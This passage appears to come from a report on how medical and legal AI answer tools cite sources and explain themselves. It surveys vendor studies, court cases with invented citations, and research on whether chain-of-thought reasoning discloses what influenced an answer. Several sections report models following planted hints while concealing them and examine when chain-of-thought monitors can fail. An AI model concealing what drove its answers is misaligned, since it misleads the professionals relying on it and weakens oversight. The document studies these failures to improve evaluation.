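van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite*, looked for the cause inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice. In one run the model received a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other an unrelated sentence of the same form. After "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", it would normally add a citation in the first run and a full stop in the second.

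They then copied internal values from one run into the other, one place at a time, and measured how far the model's preference moved between the opening bracket of a citation and the full stop. With *d* as the difference between its scores for the bracket and the full stop, the share of citing behaviour restored by a copied value was

(*d* after copying − *d* with the unrelated document) ÷ (*d* with the relevant document − *d* with the unrelated document)

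A result of 1 means that the copied value fully restored the preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

One important place was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question was the same in both runs, but the model's internal values for this word depended on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying those values between runs was enough to restore or remove the citation. Many later parts of the model also contributed. Disrupting one of them removed over 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but no single part in the middle layers could restore most of it.

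The model's internal values for the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the question and the document, in a process that may run alongside the one that produces the answer. If so, the model could cite a passage that mentions the right drug even if the passage doesn't contain the dose.

They also showed they could control the behaviour. Strengthening the parts they had identified by 20 per cent restored over 90 per cent of missing citations, and weakening another set removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening the parts raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent.

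The evidence that the model chooses citations by matching names is suggestive but incomplete. The study tested one small model on very simple questions and didn't trace how it produced its answers, so it couldn't establish that citing and answering were separate processes. The unrelated documents also contained neither the country's name nor its capital. A stricter test would check whether the model still cites a sentence that mentions Uganda but not Kampala.

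This method requires access to a model's internal values, which vendors of closed models don't usually give to customers. A hospital can still test a system from outside if it controls the documents. It could lower the threshold for the reduced dose from 30 to 20 in a copy of the dosing guideline, then ask again about the patient whose clearance is 24. If the system still recommends the reduced dose and cites the altered page, the recommendation probably didn't come from that page.

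## What checks of medical and legal answer tools in use have found

Researchers can test a system by altering a guideline only if they control the documents it searches. Many doctors and lawyers use answer tools that run on a vendor's computers and search documents the vendor chose. Outsiders can ask these tools questions and check the answers and citations, but they usually can't see how the tools produced them.

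### What doctors ask OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence is a free tool for American clinicians that searches the medical literature and writes an answer with citations. It licenses articles from leading journals, including *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA*, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). In October 2026 *JAMA* published the first large study of its use, by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues. The study found that 952,008 verified clinicians, including 556,200 physicians, sent the tool about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, and that the number of monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, according to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026).

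The researchers had a language model classify the questions. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, 51.9 per cent concerned clinical decisions. Treatment accounted for 33.1 per cent of physicians' questions and diagnosis for 13.9 per cent. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language commentary on the study, points out that most published tests of such tools use diagnostic problems and exam questions. It is therefore largely unknown how reliable the tools are for choosing a treatment or a dose, which doctors ask about more often than diagnosis.

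Depending on the specialty, between 35 and 88 per cent of questions fell outside the doctor's own field. Doctors have the most reason to ask about other fields, where they are also least likely to notice a wrong answer. The 88 per cent figure, for emergency medicine, probably overstates the problem, because emergency doctors routinely treat heart attacks and broken bones, and a question about either could count as outside their specialty.

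Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network, which publishes the journal, licenses content to the company. These ties matter less than they would in a study of the tool's accuracy, because this one only described how people used it. The accompanying editorial warned that a citation does not validate an answer, since the tool may have misinterpreted the source or the source may not apply to the patient.

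Some doctors use the tool to look up facts, and others treat it as a colleague. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, uses OpenEvidence for "a simple evidence lookup, like a drug dose", and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). A doctor interviewed by The New York Times began with factual questions but now regards the app as "a consultant, a thought partner".

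### Real references and wrong advice

OpenEvidence seems to have largely solved the problem of invented references. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave it 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no reference as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts.

They did not check whether the references supported the tool's claims. That would have taken much longer, because the answers averaged 33 citations each. Few doctors could read 33 sources between patients, so most have to choose which claims to check.

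Pharmacists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, led by Jessica Bergsbaken, examined the advice given by an AI clinical tool. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error. One was wrong dosing advice for a heart medication, including a dangerously high dose. A pharmacist can catch this kind of error by checking a drug reference.

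The other error was in an answer about managing miscarriage, where the tool summarised research that did not apply to the question. The usual citation tests can miss this because they check each sentence against its source without checking whether the source applies to the patient. A summary of a trial that enrolled women in a different situation could be accurate in every sentence and still mislead the doctor who asked.

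These examples show which errors to look for, but not how often they occur. A review of 11 evaluations, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, also found that the tool sometimes misread sources it had cited accurately. The more favourable *Promise or Precaution* had 11 clinicians in six countries look up ten common conditions. They rated about 88 per cent of the results completely or almost entirely accurate, but they were also the study's authors, and questions about common conditions are probably the easiest to answer. Results for searches from the United States also matched management guidelines better than results for searches from elsewhere. Dutch and Danish doctors had noticed a similar difference in Watson for Oncology.

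### General models against specialised tools

A hospital considering a specialised tool needs to know whether it is better than a general model, but two studies from June 2026 reached opposite conclusions.

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, published the first of these studies in *Nature Medicine*. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which belongs to an established medical reference service, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Spichak, they used 500 questions from two public sets, MedQA (based on medical licensing exams) and HealthBench (which uses health scenarios). A panel of three AI models assessed the answers.

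The journal's reviewers objected that the general models' training data might have included the public questions and answers, so the team added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Three physicians, drawn at random from a group of 12, rated each answer for correctness, completeness, clarity and safety without knowing which system had written it. The general models did better on all three sets of questions.

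OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It objected to the public questions and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate complained that the study used a small sample, could not be reproduced, and had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. The team had published its rubric and some sample questions but not the full set of 100, so outsiders could not repeat that part of the study.

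The objection to MedQA is fair, but OpenEvidence also uses the test in its own favour. In September the company announced that a new model, Darwin, had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). A perfect exam score is little evidence of how well a model handles harder problems. Boing Boing, summarising an NBC News report, mentions an unpublished study in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45 per cent of harder questions correctly, although it had scored 100 per cent on the licensing exam.

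The second study came out in favour of OpenEvidence. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that physicians had asked the tool, with identifying details removed and the wording changed. They compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. In all, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. Each system's score was

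win difference = (wins − losses) ÷ number of comparisons

A score of zero means that a system won as often as it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 per cent, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Ties were common. When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate 45 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 more accurate 15 per cent of the time, and the two equally accurate the rest of the time.

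Answer length explains some of this. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83 per cent of its comparisons, and every system had a positive accuracy score when its answer was the longer one. But OpenEvidence also beat Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own. It still led among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account, but by a smaller margin.

OpenEvidence did best on the quality of its sources, at +38.8 per cent, even though the physicians in the main analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations. They may have judged the sources by how the text described its evidence. Results were similar for a second group who did see the citations, but the median rating took 127 seconds, which is enough time to read two short answers but hardly enough to open the sources. Agreement between physicians who rated the same pair was little better than chance on how easily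 a reader could verify an answer, with a weighted kappa of 0.09.

OpenEvidence also had a hand in the study. It helped to develop the data collection, sent out the surveys and paid the physicians, although none of the authors worked for it. Anupam Jena was an author of both this study and the *JAMA* one. Another vendor, Doximity (2026), ran its own comparison and reported that physicians most often preferred its tool, DoxGPT:

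| Test | Questions | Judges | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann and colleagues | Public sets, plus 100 based on physicians' queries | AI models for the public sets, 12 physicians for the rest | General models |
| Feng and colleagues | 620 asked on OpenEvidence | 149 physicians | OpenEvidence |
| Doximity | Physicians' own clinical questions | Physicians, in 1,315 evaluations | DoxGPT (61%, against 26% for OpenEvidence) |

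Both tests that involved a vendor favoured that vendor's product, though not necessarily because of cheating. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that OpenEvidence had tuned its tool to its users, so a test built from those users' questions suits the tool. The two June studies also tested different versions of GPT and Claude. A hospital would learn more by collecting questions from its own doctors and having its own specialists judge the answers, with enough time to read the sources.

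Feng and colleagues published their questions, answers and ratings, so others can repeat the analysis. They also had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs as the physicians. The AI judges mostly agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the others. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated negatively with the physicians' (−0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1). Even combining the three judges gave a correlation of about zero (−0.07). This weakens the *Nature Medicine* study's findings from its AI panel, but not its findings from physicians.

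None of these studies measured whether patients did better. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) describes Doximity's other recent test, which covered medication doses, where a mistake can do direct harm. The test found many errors in general models and fewer in Doximity's dose-checking tool, but this is again a vendor's finding about its own product.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

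Lawyers had a similar argument two years earlier. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest American legal publishers, had added language models to their research services, and some vendors advertised their citations as free of hallucinations. In 2024 Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, tested these products in *Hallucination-Free?*. They published their test plan before collecting results, so they could not adjust the scoring to fit them.

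The researchers asked 202 questions of four kinds: general research questions, such as a lawyer might ask at the start of a case; questions that depended on a particular court or a recent change in the law; questions about simple facts of a case; and questions with a false premise. One question of the last kind asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the 2015 decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, although she had joined the majority. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI did not correct the error and added false details.

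The researchers judged separately whether each answer was right and whether its sources supported it. An answer could state the law correctly but cite a real case that did not establish the point. They called such answers "misgrounded" and counted them, along with wrong answers, as hallucinations. This definition is strict, but a lawyer who copies such a citation into a brief will have trouble when the judge reads the case. The researchers classed refusals and answers without citations as incomplete.

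Lexis+ AI gave accurate, supported answers to 65 per cent of the questions and hallucinated on 17 per cent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, another Thomson Reuters product, was accurate on 42 per cent and hallucinated on 33 per cent. GPT-4, without a legal database to search, hallucinated on 43 per cent. Searching a legal database therefore helped, but much less than the advertising implied.

Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17 per cent of questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 per cent. More than two in five of its complete answers were wrong, compared with about one in five for Lexis+ AI. A tool can lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer, so a buyer needs to see both that rate and the share of incomplete answers.

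Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study had tested Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on practical guides, instead of the Westlaw product built for questions about case law. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to the Westlaw product but the company had refused. The company then provided access, and they added the product to the study. Thomson Reuters also said that its own tests, based on how customers used the product, showed about 90 per cent accuracy. LexisNexis said that it promised real, linked citations, not perfect answers.

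These objections are partly valid. The researchers deliberately included difficult questions and false premises, so their error rates don't predict how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary work. But the company did not publish the questions behind its 90 per cent figure, so nobody else could check it. LexisNexis's promise also did not cover whether the citations supported the answers, which the study measured.

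The products tested in the Stanford study are now old. In a later comparison, published in October 2025, the testing company Vals AI gave about 200 research questions to three specialised legal tools, to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers. The AI systems scored between 74 and 78 per cent overall, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent. The legal tools' main advantage over ChatGPT was in citing suitable authorities, where they averaged 76 per cent and ChatGPT scored 70. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results don't show whether the products in the Stanford study had improved.

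### Invented cases in court

These errors are unusually easy for outsiders to see in court, because the opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and the judge may publish what went wrong. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or suggested that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database had passed 500 cases by November 2025. Charlotin says the rate rose that year from about two cases a week to two or three a day.

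The total can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI and checked properly. It includes filings by people who represented themselves and leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed. Some of the growth may also reflect judges and opponents looking harder for invented cases.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, two law firms failed to catch false citations in a brief prepared with AI tools. In 2025 a lawyer for the policyholder used CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, which Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers, and Google's Gemini to outline the brief. The lawyer sent the outline to colleagues at a second firm, who put its contents into the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About 9 of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

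Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed to oversee part of the case, wrote that the brief had at first persuaded him. He could not find the decisions it cited when he looked them up. When he asked about two of the citations, the lawyers filed a new version that still contained errors. Wilner ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

His order names the three tools but doesn't establish which of them invented the cases. No one could tell from the brief either, because a false citation looks the same whichever tool produced it. To find out, someone would need the lawyer's questions and each tool's original answers.

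### What an outsider cannot see

Similarly, testers of a closed tool often can't say which version they tested. They can establish that a citation is real, that a passage doesn't support a claim, or that a dose is too high, and they can ask the same question every month to record how the answer changes. But while research papers identify general models by number, such as GPT-5.5, they usually refer to OpenEvidence only by name. The review of 11 evaluations found that OpenEvidence's constant updates made results hard to compare. After the company announced three new models for everyday use in September 2026, results from earlier in the year may no longer have described what doctors were using.

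Users also can't see what the tool's search returned. Suppose a tool recommends an older treatment and doesn't mention a recent trial that found a better one. The doctor can't tell whether the collection lacked the trial, the search missed it or the model left it out of the answer, and each fault needs a different fix. The citations don't help, because they show only the sources the model cited, not the others it received.

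Outsiders also can't tell why a tool prefers some sources to others. Lotan and colleagues found that most of OpenEvidence's references were recent and came from prominent journals, and that in some specialties a few journals supplied a larger share than in others. Those journals may have published the best evidence, but OpenEvidence also licenses articles from certain publishers and may find or quote those articles more easily because it has the full text. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need to run the same questions with and without the licensed articles, and only the company can arrange that test.

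## Reasons a language model gives for its own answer

Users who can't see inside a closed tool can still ask it for reasons, and a language model will nearly always give some. Many models also write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can easily take this text for an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, estimated that 16 of 42 recent medical AI papers using chains of thought treated the chains as a way to make a model interpretable.

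MYCIN took its explanations from its history tree, a record that included a user's guess that an organism was *E. coli*. A language model has no such record. It writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, and they may not include everything that affected the answer. If a referral letter contains another doctor's guess, the model may adopt the guess and give sound medical reasons for it without mentioning the letter.

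The reasons a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, because each new word depends on the words already written. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. Researchers change the question or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, because nobody yet knows how to read the model's full computation and compare it with the text.

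### Planting a hint

Suppose an exam question describes a woman who takes a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water. Her muscles are weak and her heart tracing shows flattened T waves. The options are (A) low potassium, (B) high potassium, (C) low sodium and (D) high calcium. The model correctly answers A. A researcher then asks again, adding that a professor of medicine believes the answer is C. The model now answers C, explaining that diuretics can lower sodium, which can cause weakness.

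Both statements are true, and a busy reader might accept them. But they don't account for the heart tracing, and they leave out the professor, whose opinion was the only difference between the two questions. Over many questions, the researcher calculates

disclosure rate = switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning discloses the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test, which checks whether a model discloses a hint that changed its answer, in 2023. In May 2025 Chen and colleagues applied it to models trained to reason at length, using general exam questions and graduate-level science questions. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer and a leaked answer key. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where the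 hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models disclosed the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate well. Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In the first, another language model judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. In the second, a program counted the hint as disclosed if the reasoning contained a telltale phrase, such as a reference to the professor, and a panel of models judged the remaining cases.

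| Hint | Reasoning relied on it (first method) | Phrase match or panel (second method) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The disclosure rate depends heavily on how disclosure is defined. When the hint was a professor's opinion, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but the judge thought that only about half of it relied on that opinion. DeepSeek-R1 had a disclosure rate of 74.8 per cent in this study, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had reported. Young suggests that plainer hints, a more generous judge and updates to the model may explain the difference. Disclosure rates from different studies are therefore hard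 to compare.

Many users also never see the full reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) estimates that someone who reads only the final answer would miss 55.4 per cent of the influences that the reasoning discloses.

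### Newer models and medical questions

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer and planted a wrong answer in the metadata as a hint. They measured how often the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, then subtracted how often it chose the same answer with no hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. Some vendors release only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the summaries may have left out a few mentions of the hint.

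In medicine, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, asked three commercial models 100 questions based on American licensing exams. They added a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, the results were:

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
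| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanations that mentioned the hint | Almost none | 51% | Almost none |

Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other models but followed it about as readily. Evaluators therefore need to score whether a model follows a hint separately from whether it mentions the hint, as the medical benchmark *MedOmni-45°* (2025) does. The hint was unusually blunt, and models trained to follow instructions may have treated it as an instruction. A colleague's tentative diagnosis in the notes might have less effect or be harder to recognise as a hint.

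### Cutting or changing the reasoning

A second kind of test keeps the question the same and changes the written steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asked for the answer at that point. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Most of the reasoning on the science questions therefore came after the answer was effectively settled.

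The researchers also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. One problem asked for 24 per cent of 30 per cent, which is 7.2 per cent. When they changed the 24 to 20, the model clearly used the altered step. It calculated 6 per cent, found no such option and chose 4.67 per cent.

Two further checks tested whether the written reasoning concealed other work by the model. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy, so extra processing time alone didn't explain why writing steps helped. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, which is evidence against the model storing information in its choice of words.

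Deleting or editing sentences in a model's reasoning can miss the kind of influence that a planted hint reveals. If a researcher deletes the sentence about low sodium from the diuretic example and the model goes back to answering low potassium, that sentence affected the answer, but the model may have written it because of the professor's opinion. If the answer stays the same, the sentence wasn't needed, though it could still accurately describe something the model had already worked out.

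The hint test has a different limitation, because it detects only the influence that the researcher planted. Reasoning that mentions the professor may still be inaccurate elsewhere, and if the model ignores the hint, researchers learn nothing about its reasoning from the test.

How researchers return edited text to the model also matters. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a study of models that read medical images, points out that a model may follow an edited passage simply because the user presented it as evidence. Putting the passage where the model's own reasoning would go is a stricter test, but it requires a model that researchers can run themselves.

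### Removing the facts that a model cites

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, calls faithfulness "the clearest gap" in the field. The main medical studies so far have removed facts from the question to test whether the answer depends on a fact the model cited. They have not removed steps from the reasoning to test whether writing about that fact affected the answer.

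Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3 per cent of the concepts.

Bolla and colleagues use the example of a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart. GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone, citing DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It gave the same answer when the jaw and palate were deleted, but changed its answer when the heart defect was deleted. They therefore class the facial features as a reason that the model cited but didn't use.

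That conclusion is too strong. A doctor might diagnose pneumonia from a fever, a cough and an X-ray, and the fever would be one of the reasons even though the doctor would probably make the same diagnosis without it. In the study, deletions changed correct answers less often than incorrect ones, and the score for cited concepts that mattered was 0.21 for correct answers and 0.40 for incorrect ones. This may be because easy cases tend to contain more evidence than the answer needs.

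Some of the changes in answer after a deletion may also have been due to chance. When the researchers asked the same question ten times, the least consistent model gave its usual answer only 73 per cent of the time.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test and found that about 10 per cent of deletions changed the answer. They also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but this compares rates for groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and 8 incorrectly, so correcting just a few of the 8 could produce a high rate of improvement. Across all questions, the deletions slightly lowered every model's accuracy.

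### Changing the law that a model cites

Lawyers expect a decision to depend on the authority it names. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this on seven models with public parameters by keeping the facts of a case the same and changing the legal question. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent. The question is whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, or, in the other version, Article 3, which prohibits torture.

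The instructions required the models to name the relevant authority, and they named the right one in 66.7 to 100 per cent of answers. The verdict changed much less reliably when the authority did:

| Material | Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases and US Supreme Court opinions | A different article or area of law | 30–76.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | A different contractual obligation | 43.3–50% |
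| US decisions citing a precedent | The precedent's name replaced by "Doe v. Roe" | 0–21.7% |

The last row is weak evidence of unfaithfulness because the surrounding text still described the legal issue, so a good lawyer could have reached the same answer without knowing the precedent's name. In the other tests, the same verdict may be correct under both authorities.

Sadhu and colleagues addressed this second problem by separately examining cases where the correct verdicts differed. Twelve of the 30 confidentiality-agreement cases qualified, and the models changed their verdict in 50 to 66.7 per cent of them, whereas a model that applied the clauses correctly would have changed it in all 12.

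But ordinary mistakes could produce the same result. The models' accuracy on these agreements ranged from 57.7 to 76.7 per cent. If a model gets each version right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its verdicts will differ 58 per cent of the time (49 per cent when both are right and 9 per cent when both are wrong). The test therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores a clause from one that misreads it. In either case, a correctly named clause is little assurance that the verdict follows from it.

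### Problems that need written steps

Most of these tests use questions that a model can answer with little or no written reasoning. But according to Dhoot and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps, the text has to contain part of the computation, which a reader can then inspect.

Dhoot and colleagues tested this by disguising the hint to a wrong answer as a sum of letters, such as X + D. Each letter stands for a number, starting with A as 0, and the remainder after dividing the sum by 4 gives the option. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2, or option C. Most models rarely followed such a hint without showing the calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed it fairly often but almost always disclosed it. Qwen3.5-122B was the clearest exception, at 17 points above its baseline, though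 its puzzle was slightly different.

METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, describes a similar result in its progress report for June to August 2025. When a model needed written steps to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that the model had used it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* suggests thinking of the text as a scratchpad rather than a full account of the model's reasoning. Even an incomplete scratchpad can be useful. For example, if a model writes out a kidney clearance calculation with the wrong weight, a pharmacist can catch the error.

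In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object to calling reasoning unfaithful merely because it omits a hint, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. In some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other tests.

They also generated many chains of thought for each question and measured how often at least one in a group of a given size mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the figure for one small model was close to 90 per cent with groups of 16. This suggests that the model could disclose the influence but often left it out. The result is of little help to a doctor, who normally reads only one chain of thought. If each chain had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, independently of the others, a group of 16 would include a mention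 about 90 per cent of the time. Larger groups made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern.

Necessary reasoning can also omit a reason that matters. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, had small models choose among ten thyroid conditions using facts such as age, sex and blood results. They concentrated on cases where the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of finding the right diagnosis without writing out its reasoning. They then deleted one fact and generated up to 2,000 new chains of thought for each version. The minimum share of correct answers that the fact influenced is

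(correct rate with the fact − correct rate without it) ÷ correct rate with the fact

If a model is right 50 per cent of the time when given the patient's sex and 40 per cent of the time without it, sex influenced at least a fifth of its correct answers. For the model studied most closely, this share averaged at least 19 per cent, but the model almost never gave sex as a reason. The average covers only cases where deleting the patient's sex had a clear effect, so it doesn't apply to all patients.

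The researchers also added the patient's sex after the model had settled on an answer. Adding it at that point had only about 7 per cent of the usual effect, so most of the influence must have come through the written steps, even though the model rarely gave sex as a reason in them. Sex can be a legitimate clue in thyroid disease, but a doctor reviewing the reasoning could not have judged whether the model had given it too much weight.

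### What a professional can do with a plausible rationale

The quality of the writing is a poor guide to whether the reasons match the decision. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT's explanations of its decisions in a simulated appeal with explanations judges and law students wrote in earlier studies, and found them roughly similar in clarity and sophistication. People's reasons can also fail to match their decisions. Three of the 31 judges voted to reverse a conviction after giving reasons that supported upholding it.

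A doctor or lawyer can still use a rationale as a list of claims to check. In the diuretic example, the doctor can confirm that diuretics sometimes lower sodium, then ask what explains the heart tracing. A false statement or an unexplained finding is a good reason to distrust the answer. If every statement is correct, the doctor has some support for the answer but can't tell whether the model would have given it without the professor's opinion. Similarly, if the reasons don't mention the patient's sex, that isn't evidence that sex played no part.

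Asking a model a question before offering an opinion removes one possible influence on its answer. Asking again with a fact changed can reveal others, although a single different answer might be due to chance. An auditor can test this systematically by running a few hundred cases with and without a referring doctor's guess, several times each, and counting how often the recommendation changes. As Bürger and colleagues point out, this measures the guess's influence across many answers but can't establish whether the guess affected a particular one.

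## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A doctor who receives an explanation with a recommendation can check the reasoning, or can find it convincing and accept it without checking. The builders of expert systems had good reason to think that doctors wanted explanations. Researchers tested only later whether explanations improved people's decisions, and the results are mixed.

### What doctors asked for

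Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Explanation came first. These are some of the averages:

| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
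| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

This doesn't mean that the doctors valued explanations above accuracy. The statement about diagnosis was a demand for a perfect record, which no human consultant has, and none of the 15 statements was a demand for a system as accurate as a good specialist.

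The sample was also unusual. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, taught by people who worked on such systems. The other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors nearby who responded to a mailing sent to 149. More than half of the whole sample had some experience with computers. Teach and Shortliffe admitted they couldn't generalise with certainty to the country's doctors, although they saw no reason to expect a very different result from a national survey.

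Even a perfect sample would have shown only what doctors thought they wanted, not whether an explanation would change or improve their decisions.

### Experiments on acceptance

In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) asked 20 practising financial auditors to judge the conclusions of a simulated expert system that offered traces, justifications and strategic explanations. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs most. This is consistent with Clancey's trouble with the tetracycline rule, since someone who doubts a rule learns little from hearing that the program applied it.

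An earlier, larger experiment had a similar result. Everett (1994), in *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, gave 260 students a simulated system for matching products with manufacturing processes. Students' opinions of the system depended heavily on whether it gave justifications. The justifications affected even their ratings of how easy the system was to use, although they did not make it any easier or harder to use. A good reason for one conclusion can apparently improve people's opinion of the whole program.

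Everett also found that having to press a single key could affect whether someone looked at an explanation. In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experiments to date and similarly concluded that people don't use explanations that take "too much" effort to get. They recommended fitting explanations to the case at hand, and either showing them automatically where this wouldn't get in the way or putting them behind a link.

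According to the same review, users want an explanation when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they need a particular fact to continue. This is a problem for any system that gives explanations only on request, because a doctor who finds a wrong recommendation plausible has no reason to type WHY.

Gregor and Benbasat found that well-designed explanations improved people's performance and learning. But they also counted greater trust and acceptance as benefits, as did many other researchers in this area. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to hold in other fields where decisions are important and hard to verify. A persuasive explanation for a wrong answer is likely to do the most harm in those same fields.

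### Why acceptance is the wrong measure

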